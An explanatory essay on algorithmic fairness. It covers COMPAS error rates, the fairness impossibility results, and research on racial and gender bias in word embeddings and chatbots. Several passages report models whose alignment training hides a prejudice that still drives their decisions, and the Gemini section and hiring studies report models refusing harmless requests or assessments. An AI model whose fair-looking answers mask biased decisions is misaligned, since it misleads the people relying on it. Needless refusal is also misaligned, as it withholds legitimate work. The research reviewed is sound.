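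The main finding has held up better. Chouldechova still found a large gap in false positives when only scores of 8 or more counted as high-risk, as some critics thought they should. The gap persisted among people charged with minor offences. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall share of people arrested again from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the precision but has little effect on the false positive and miss rates.

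### Why both findings can be true

Chouldechova showed that the four percentages in the table are tied together. If *p* is a group's base rate, *v* the precision and *m* the miss rate, then

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

The program correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share of the group who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

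Suppose a program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

The program is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating in the first group. To close that gap, the court would have to accept a difference in precision or in misses. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS could have lowered the Black false positive rate to the white rate, at equal precision, only by missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28. If precision could differ a little, COMPAS could match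 the rates while missing far fewer reoffenders. A court could allow that difference by setting separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants, which supporters of colour-blindness would reject.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, whichever group they belong to.
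2. People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

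*y* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*)

If *p* differs between the groups while *x* and *y* don't, the equation can hold for both groups only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. Similarly, a system that nearly meets all three conditions must have nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also covers scores that people assign, so it would still apply if a court went back to judges' own estimates of risk.

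### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think ProPublica used the wrong test. They would have a court decide how much risk to accept and apply that limit to everyone. If preventing one violent crime justifies jailing up to four people, the court should jail people whose risk is above 25 per cent. In Broward County the police arrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants for a new violent offence, so more Black defendants will be over any such limit, including some who would have done nothing.

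Corbett-Davies and Goel estimate that the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates would be to jail white defendants above a risk of 17 per cent and Black defendants above 31 per cent. (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures, but the argument after it makes the meaning clear.) A white defendant with a 20 per cent risk would then go to jail, while a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk would go home. The researchers argue that this could harm both groups, because most victims of violence know their attacker and a lenient limit for Black defendants would leave Black communities with more crime.

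They also show that a false positive rate can improve when people are treated worse. Suppose a court jails 200 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not have reoffended. Prosecutors then start charging another 1,000 Black residents with minor drug offences, and the court releases them all because their risk of violence is low. If none of them reoffends, the false positive rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent.

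Calibration has weaknesses too. A bank might score applicants by postcode alone. Suppose that in one mostly Black postcode, 80 of 100 applicants have a 5 per cent risk of default and 20 have a 55 per cent risk, so the average is 15 per cent. If the bank lends only below 10 per cent, it rejects all 100, including the 80 low-risk applicants. The scores are still calibrated by race as long as Black and white applicants within a postcode default equally often. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining.

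A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for another. Among Broward defendants with a COMPAS score of 7, more than 60 per cent of the men reoffended but fewer than half of the women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises the philosopher Lily Hu's argument that a score can't mean the same thing for every group a person belongs to unless the predictions are perfect. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS fails by its own standard for women, although the company offered a separate test for women that Broward County didn't use.

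*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that error rates are relevant to fairness. In Hellman's view, calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the miss rate across groups, which for COMPAS was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. If jailing a harmless person is equally bad whatever the person's race, and so is releasing a dangerous one, this difference needs explaining. But the ratio also depends on base rates, so Hellman treats the difference as a reason to suspect biased data or a repeated injustice, not as proof.

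Her distinction between belief and action is hard to maintain in a courtroom. A judge who jails everyone with a score above 7 is acting on a belief about how much risk that score represents. If the same score represents a lower risk for women than for men, the judge will jail women who are less dangerous than men who go free.

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) goes further than Corbett-Davies and Goel, examining eleven proposed criteria and arguing that only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. His example involves no prejudice. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

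| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Miss rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The base rates are equal and nobody could predict the coins better, yet the program makes twice as many mistakes about people in Room B, only because their coins are closer to 50/50. If the program is fair, then fairness can't require equal error rates.

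The argument counts against the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it is weaker as a defense of COMPAS. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences both how people behave and what a program can learn about them. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration alone is probably not enough for fairness. A coin's label gives the true chance for that coin, whereas a defendant's score depends on how often the police arrested other people with similar answers. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a reply called *People are not coins* concludes that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the criteria he rejects may be necessary for them.

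Some philosophers say the answer depends on what people do with the score. If a higher-risk rating brought help with housing or drug treatment, a high false positive rate would give people little to complain about. If the rating added ten months to a sentence, then among defendants who never reoffended, Black defendants would serve about 2.1 months more on average than white defendants (ten months times the 21-point gap in false positive rates). Hedden would say that the sentencing rule is then unfair, not the prediction. That may be right, but the defendant serves the extra time either way, and it makes the court responsible for a problem that the vendor's statistics didn't reveal.

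### When the record counts arrests instead of offences

All the COMPAS figures measure reoffending by new arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police forces cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people recorded as not reoffending did commit new crimes.

That matters most if the police catch one group more often than another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each, 500 people have a criminal record, and 60 per cent of them reoffend. The other 500 have none, and 20 per cent reoffend. The police arrest 75 per cent of the reoffenders in Group A and 50 per cent in Group B, and never arrest anyone by mistake. A model given each person's group, or a neighbourhood that reveals it, learns the following scores.

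| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk with a record | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model's score with a record | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| True risk without a record | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model's score without a record | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Rated high-risk at a cut-off of 0.4 | 500 people | Nobody |
| Share of non-offenders rated high-risk | 200 of 600 (33%) | 0 of 600 |

The model is perfectly calibrated to arrests. The police do arrest 45 per cent of the people in Group A with a score of 0.45. But the model is badly wrong about conduct, because it rates one group as 50 per cent more dangerous than the other when people in both behave identically.

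Suppose instead that the model is given only whether people have a record. It scores everyone with a record at 0.375, the average of 0.45 and 0.30, so people with the same conduct get the same score. But an auditor who checks the scores against arrests will find that people in Group B with that score are arrested only 30 per cent of the time, and will report a bias against Group B. In this case the fair model fails the calibration test that the prejudiced model passes.

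Real arrest records resemble this example more for some crimes than for others. Ample evidence shows that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, so researchers have often preferred to predict violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that choice on about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016.

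Police arrested the offender in 56 per cent of cases with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62 against 44 per cent) and robbery (36 against 19 per cent), but small for murder and rape. Much of the overall gap came from differences between places. In Memphis, 89 per cent of simple assault offenders were Black, and 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, the figures were 57 and 54 per cent. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar.

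The study covers only crimes known to the police and can't establish why arrests were rarer in places with more Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Either way, a model trained on violent arrests in those states would tend to understate the risk from Black offenders, while a model trained on drug arrests would probably overstate it.

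If Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County had reoffended equally often, the police would have had to catch Black reoffenders 1.3 times as often as white ones to produce base rates of 51 and 39 per cent. That is quite possible for minor crimes. To produce the gap in violent arrests, 21 against 12 per cent, the ratio would have had to be 1.75. The evidence from the 16 states does not suggest that police catch Black offenders more often, but rather the opposite, although Florida was not one of those states. Skewed arrests may therefore account for some of the overall difference, but probably not for all of the difference in violence.

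### What each view counts as prejudice

When groups behave alike and only their records differ, nearly everyone finds something prejudiced, but they disagree about what it is. People who trace prejudice to the data would blame the arrest records. Those who emphasise developers' choices would blame whoever accepted arrest as the label, much as they blame the use of cost to measure medical need. Critics of neutrality such as Watson-Daniels would add that calling arrests "crime" hides how the police behaved. People who think algorithms can be fairer than humans would agree that the scores are wrong and ask for a better label. Supporters of colour-blindness would condemn an officer who chose suspects by race, and a model that used race as an input. But most of them would not call a model prejudiced if it used only neighbourhood and criminal record and nobody had chosen those inputs for a racial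 purpose.

The views divide more sharply when the difference between groups is real but past injustice produced it. Suppose Black borrowers in a lender's accurate records default more often because earlier discrimination left their families with no savings for a bad month. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past discrimination helped create such differences, including those in reoffending, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying them accurately. Supporters of colour-blindness agree, provided the lender ignores race. So do many who favour algorithms, although some would let an institution correct the result openly, as the researchers did when they added racial limits to the New York bail model. Hedden suggests that the remedy may be something other than changing the algorithm, such as reparations, changes to the tax code or different risk limits for different groups.

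Critics of neutrality see this as the central case of prejudice, because the lender disadvantages people again for what earlier lenders did to their parents. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests. These definitions treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, so a lender who predicts defaults accurately and turns poor families away counts as unbiased. He would instead measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. People who emphasise developers' choices hold the developer responsible for deciding whether to reproduce the difference. Those who trace prejudice to the data would say that the record is accurate and the injustice is in the world it describes, but this doesn't settle how the lender should act on the record.

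A real difference between groups can also mislead about an individual. Many people who live in poor neighbourhoods would repay a loan, but their records look like those of neighbours who would not, and they have few ways to show that they are different. The philosopher David Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Supporters of colour-blindness object strongly when the misleading fact is race or sex, and much less when it is a postcode. Critics of neutrality object to both, since disadvantaged people more often have the features that count against them. Those who trace prejudice to the data think an association that is accurate on average becomes prejudice when someone uses it where it is unacceptable. Those who emphasise developers' choices would ask whether the lender ignored better information, as the bank did when it looked only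 at postcodes. Defenders of algorithms regard such mistakes as ordinary errors and ask whether a loan officer would have made fewer.

Any prediction short of certainty will be wrong about somebody, and not every such mistake can be prejudice. But an institution can decide not to act on a real difference between groups. Airports scan everyone's bags even though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything forbidden, and most people think that is fair.

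Evidence could settle whether a difference in the data is false. Researchers could ask a random sample of released defendants in Broward County, in confidence, what offences they had committed, and compare their answers with arrests and victims' reports. Some people would lie, perhaps more in one group than in the other, so no single source would be enough. If people who had committed the same offences were equally likely to be arrested whatever their race, Northpointe's defence would be much stronger. Evidence could also show whether better information would reduce both kinds of error by separating people whom a score wrongly groups together. It could help establish how much of a true difference came from discrimination. It could not determine whether the borrower, the lender or the taxpayer should bear the cost of that discrimination, or how many harmless people a court may jail to prevent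 one violent crime.

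## Does training a model to be fair remove the prejudice or hide it?

A developer who finds a learned association unacceptable can try to remove it from the model. Researchers first tried this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used an embedding trained on Google News articles. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The same arithmetic turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

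The researchers had the embedding generate 150 pairs of words that differed in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and ten online workers judged each pair. At least half the workers found a stereotype in 29 of the pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

### Removing gender from word embeddings

To locate gender in the embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's. They then found the single direction that best accounted for the ten differences. If *g* is an arrow of length 1 in that direction and *w* is the arrow for a word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", the corrected word is

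*w*′ = (*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*) / |*w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*|

Here *w* · *g* measures how far the word leans towards one sex. The subtraction removes the lean, and the division restores the arrow's length to 1. Words such as "queen" keep their gender. A further step makes both words in a pair like "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from every neutral word, so "babysit" is as close to one as to the other.

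The table shows the effect on three words, each represented by three invented numbers. The first number is the word's gender lean, negative for female and positive for male.

| Word | Before | After | Cosine with "nurse" before | Cosine with "nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| receptionist | (−0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| captain | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) | −0.36 | 0 |

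None of the words leans towards either sex any more, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that words in the corrected embedding still grouped by their original gender lean. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards women and the 500 that had leaned most towards men, and had a program sort the corrected versions into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected words predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Another research team had trained an embedding to collect gender information in one number that users could then delete. With that number deleted, the clusters still matched the original lean 85.6 per cent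 of the time, and the classifier was 96.5 per cent accurate.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hide it. A résumé program built on a corrected embedding could learn from past rejections to mark down one typically female word, then extend the penalty to words close to it in the embedding.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this problem, which they called indirect bias, but they warned that two words with the same gender lean can be similar for good reasons, as "mathematician" and "geometry" are. Gonen and Goldberg's most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which have related meanings and would be close together in any sensible embedding, so the 92.5 per cent overstates how much stereotype survived. Among occupations alone, the correlation between a job's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours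 fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after the correction.

### Naming a group and implying it

Chatbot developers mainly rely on alignment training with human ratings to make their models fair. Researchers who test these models distinguish overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt only implies the group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message spoken in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, the rule-governed variety of English associated with Black Americans, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead. The researchers put each version into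 a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For the paired tweets, the association of an adjective *x* with the dialect is the average over all pairs of

log [P(*x* | African American English version) / P(*x* | standard version)]

which is above zero if the dialect makes the adjective more likely. They also used unpaired tweets, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

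Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models. OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3.5 but not GPT-3, so the researchers compared the two to see what those ratings had changed. Favourability runs from −2 to 2 and is based on people's ratings of the adjectives.

| Model | Top adjectives when the prompt names African Americans | Favourability | Top adjectives when only the dialect implies them | Favourability |
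|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | −0.22 | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | 1.05 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | −1.03 |

(The journal prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, has the sign, and the reported test statistic fits only the negative value.)

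The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. These trials were unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect. The models also matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Hofmann and colleagues ran similar tests with Appalachian English and garbled text, and found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard spelling could not explain the stereotypes.

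Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human ratings obscure a model's racism while leaving it in place. Their evidence is stronger for the second half of that claim. GPT-3.5, which was trained with human ratings, showed much more favorable overt associations than GPT-3 but no significant difference in covert ones, though the two models may also differ in other ways. "Obscure" implies that both results come from a single prejudice. But a model could learn separately how people write about Black Americans and how people mock or look down on African American English, and the ratings may have corrected only the first association. Hofmann and colleagues themselves call the dialect stereotypes a fundamentally different kind of bias. Either way, the improvement does not help an applicant who writes in the dialect.

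### Stereotypes in choices between two people

Prompts that don't use dialect can also get around alignment training. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) found stereotypes even when prompts named the groups or used typical names. On an existing test with questions that lacked the necessary information, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly replied that it couldn't tell 98 per cent of the time. The study instead gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group labels or names after each.

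The bias score adds the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype and subtracts 1, so 0 means no stereotype and 1 is the maximum. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 gave all eight unpleasant words to "black" and all eight pleasant ones to "white", a score of 1. This score probably exaggerates the prejudice against people, because English speakers also use "black" for gloomy things that have nothing to do with race. With African and Arab names, the bias was smaller but did not disappear.

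The researchers then asked the models for decisions. When GPT-4 invented short profiles of a Black and a white candidate and recommended one as an executive and the other as a secretary, it tended to choose the white candidate as the executive. Given a married couple named Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. Across eight models that had been through alignment training, decisions were significantly biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models declined to answer in about 20 per cent of cases.

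These prompts make the model assign one role to each person, so even a slight bias can determine every answer, much as the cut-off turned a small majority into a rule in the hiring example. The bias was weaker when the researchers asked GPT-4 about one person at a time. It agreed that female students should study science 91 per cent of the time, and humanities 100 per cent. But a recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank a shortlist is asking it to compare people, so the larger bias is relevant to hiring.

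GPT-4's word choices also predicted its decisions. The odds of a decision that disadvantaged the stereotyped group were about 2.7 times as high when the word score was 1 as when it was 0. But GPT-4 chose the words and made the decision in the same prompt, so the word choices may have influenced the decision.

### Why human ratings miss some prejudices

The way developers collect ratings could produce these results. A rater usually sees one request and two possible answers, and picks the better answer. The reward model learns to predict the choice by giving each answer a score *r*. A standard formula is

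P(rater prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−[*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)]</sup>)

where *x* is the request and *a* and *b* are the answers. Both answers respond to the same *x*.

An answer that calls Black people lazy is offensive on its own, so raters reject it and the model learns not to write it. But if two people describe the same experience, one in standard English and one in African American English, the chatbot might suggest that the first become an economist and the second a guard. Each suggestion looks reasonable to a rater who sees only one of the requests. The prejudice shows only when the two suggestions are compared, and training never compares answers to different requests unless a developer deliberately adds such comparisons. Hofmann and colleagues report that common collections of rating data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Some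 reward models also score the dialect lower, which would make the problem worse.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that alignment training teaches a model to "state the unbiased answer" while the biased association still drives its decisions. The evidence from Hofmann and Bai fits that description, but neither team examined what happened inside the models.

A related experiment suggests that models' safety training responds to words that name a group. Haq and Saldías collected over 24,000 responses from two openly available models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. When the user claimed to be a Black man, the models refused more requests. When the user wrote the request in African American English instead, refusals fell almost to zero, but the answers on subjects such as politics and religion were more negative. The researchers used only one wording for each dialect, and the African American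 English one began "Yo, I'ma need some help", so the effect could come from informality as much as from dialect.

### The reversal on names

If raters and developers mainly correct the bias they can see, bias against names on résumés should be among the first kinds they correct, because economists have used such names to expose discrimination by employers for more than twenty years. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 for this bias. They matched invented applicants to 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only their names differed, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each applicant should get a telephone interview.

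A pair reveals a bias only when its two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, is 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. For two of the nine, the margin could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The table gives some of the results, and positive numbers mean an advantage for white or male names.

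| Model | White names over Black names | Male names over female names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the prejudice in the models' text and then, at least at OpenAI, moved closer to neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and because they studied only one model from 2023, they can't show that other models of that time favoured white men.

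Some evidence suggests that many models of that generation did not favour men in hiring. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports experiments from a 2024 thesis on seven models from around that time, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models 120 real résumés with male or female names, or with neutral names followed by pronouns. The models were about 14 per cent more likely overall to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all of them except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. Across all industries combined, the gap was under three cents on the dollar for every model, much smaller than the actual pay gap in the United States.

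The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate prompts, so a model could not have lowered its pay offer because it had just favoured a woman. They speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems to be about bias. Telling the models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion did not reliably reduce the gaps, and neither did asking them for reasons.

The preference for women also appears in Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and tested them on five models with twelve pairs of male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and not significant in Llama 3.3. It appeared for secretaries and nurses as well as for doctors and finance managers. The résumés came from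 an English-language collection, so the study tests Japanese names and résumé conventions more than Japanese careers.

An instruction to ignore the applicant's name and sex made no meaningful difference overall, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the gap. It was bound to, because the paired résumés differed only in the name, whereas real résumés contain other proxies for sex. Deleting names also made GPT-4o refuse to assess 42 per cent of the résumés.

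### Google's Gemini and crude correction

The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War and America's Founding Fathers as people of various races. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests.

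Gemini's correction had a reasonable aim, since image generators often produce a white man when a user asks only for a doctor. But it also applied when the user had specified a time and place that largely settled who should appear. Like the words OpenAI secretly added to DALL-E 2 prompts, a correction of this kind can change who appears in a picture without changing what the model associates with the job. A company that counted the women and Black people in Gemini's pictures of doctors might have thought the problem was solved even if those associations remained.

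### Names and dialect in the same models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested how names and dialect affect the answers of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short self-introductions that differed only in the name in one experiment, and about texts that differed only in dialect in the other. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

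| Question about the writer or text | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |

All 19 models rated Black-named people as slightly more hireable, though the difference was not significant for any single model. Arab names had a larger advantage of 7.6 points, which was significant for 12 models. Asian names had an advantage of about 3 points, and Hispanic names had none. But all 19 models gave the same text a lower hireability rating when it was in African American English, and the difference was significant for 14 of them.

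Törnberg's explanation is that developers correct the prejudices that audits easily find. An auditor can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores, but dialect is harder to test systematically. This would also explain why Black names raised hireability ratings but lowered self-discipline ratings, which few auditors ask about. The lower pay offers in Gerszberg and colleagues' study fit the same pattern.

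The dialect experiment has weaknesses. It used only 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages. Törnberg made the dialect versions by adding features from a list, such as "ain't" and "gon'", and a native speaker might not combine so many in one introduction. The texts also contained almost nothing relevant to a job (for example, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine."), so a model may rely on dialect more than it would with a full résumé. Törnberg also did not compare the dialect with equally informal standard English.

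The largest gaps are also the hardest to interpret. A model that rates a text as lacking a "professional tone" may be accurately describing what American employers consider professional, without implying that the writer is less able. This explanation is less convincing for hireability. If the models were predicting how employers would react, Black names should have lowered the score too, because employers still discriminate against applicants with those names. The explanation also can't easily account for why 16 of the 19 models rated the writers of the dialect as less intelligent.

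*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) found similar results with a larger set of texts, the 2,019 pairs of tweets from Hofmann's study, whose dialect versions came from real users. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 for twelve traits. They rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, polite and articulate, and more aggressive. The gap widened when the model rated both versions side by side, though not consistently in other versions of Llama. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that comparisons bring out more bias than separate judgements.

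Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the bias worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment training suppresses prejudice whenever a prompt makes the group explicit. The label may not have resembled anything that raters had penalised, because it names a way of speaking rather than a race. Deciding whether to hire Lakisha is also a different task from scoring a tweet for rudeness. The training may have corrected only particular combinations of cue and question, which would be consistent with Törnberg's explanation.

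Outsiders can't confirm that explanation because they don't know which examples developers used. If it is right, dialect bias should start to shrink once developers expect auditors to look for it. Some of the models Törnberg tested came out before Hofmann's study appeared in 2024, and others came out after. All of them penalised the dialect, but the two studies used different texts and questions, so comparing them can't show whether the penalty has changed.

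### Training on dialect and editing inside the model

If ratings miss dialect because nobody compares the two versions, a developer could train a model on that comparison directly, as Kondapally and colleagues did. They trained a model to give both versions of each tweet the score it had given the standard one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the bias for several traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model rated tweets one at a time. The improvement did not hold consistently when it rated them side by side. As with the corrected embeddings, training reduced the bias on the measure the researchers had targeted, but some of it remained on another.

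Other researchers edit the numbers a language model computes as it reads. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who found in 2025 that instructions to be fair stopped working once prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks located directions for race and sex among the model's internal numbers, much as Bolukbasi had in an embedding, and moved every candidate to the same neutral point along them. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. They measured the model's decisions and didn't test, as Gonen and Goldberg had, whether a classifier could still recover race or sex. An employer can't use the method on a chatbot it can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface, and a direction found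 from names may do nothing about prejudice based on dialect.

### How to tell removal from concealment

Whether training removed a model's prejudice or only hid it matters when the cue or the question differs from those used in training. It hardly matters to an applicant whose résumé reveals race only through a name, as long as the decision is fair. To find out which happened, a researcher could correct a model using only names and interview decisions, then test it with other cues, such as dialect, clubs and colleges, and other questions, such as pay and character. If the training removed a general prejudice, the gaps between groups should shrink on all these tests. Gaps that shrink only for names and interviews would mean that the training corrected little beyond the cases it covered.

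When training corrects only some biased behavior, it may have hidden a prejudice or failed to reach a separate one. To find out which, researchers would need copies of the same model from before and after alignment training. Suppose that before training, Black names made the model more likely to write "lazy" and less likely to recommend an interview, and that both effects later disappeared. The researchers could look for the internal numbers that had linked the names with laziness. If those numbers had barely changed, and blocking a later step in the model brought the old decisions back, then the training had hidden the association. If nothing the researchers altered brought the decisions back, the training would more likely have removed it.

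To tell whether a model uses race in its decisions, researchers have to change the numbers inside it that encode race and see whether the decisions change. Detecting race in those numbers with a classifier would not be enough because, as with the X-ray models, information can be present without affecting the output.

Researchers could also retrain the corrected model on a small amount of biased text, and do the same with a similar model that had never learned the prejudice. If the corrected model picked up the prejudice much faster, some of the association had probably survived.

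A model can pass any of these tests and still contain information about stereotypes. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias, because it might be unable to detect a stereotype. An employer, for example, might want a chatbot to flag references that praise women only for being pleasant but men for their results, which it can't do without information about that stereotype.
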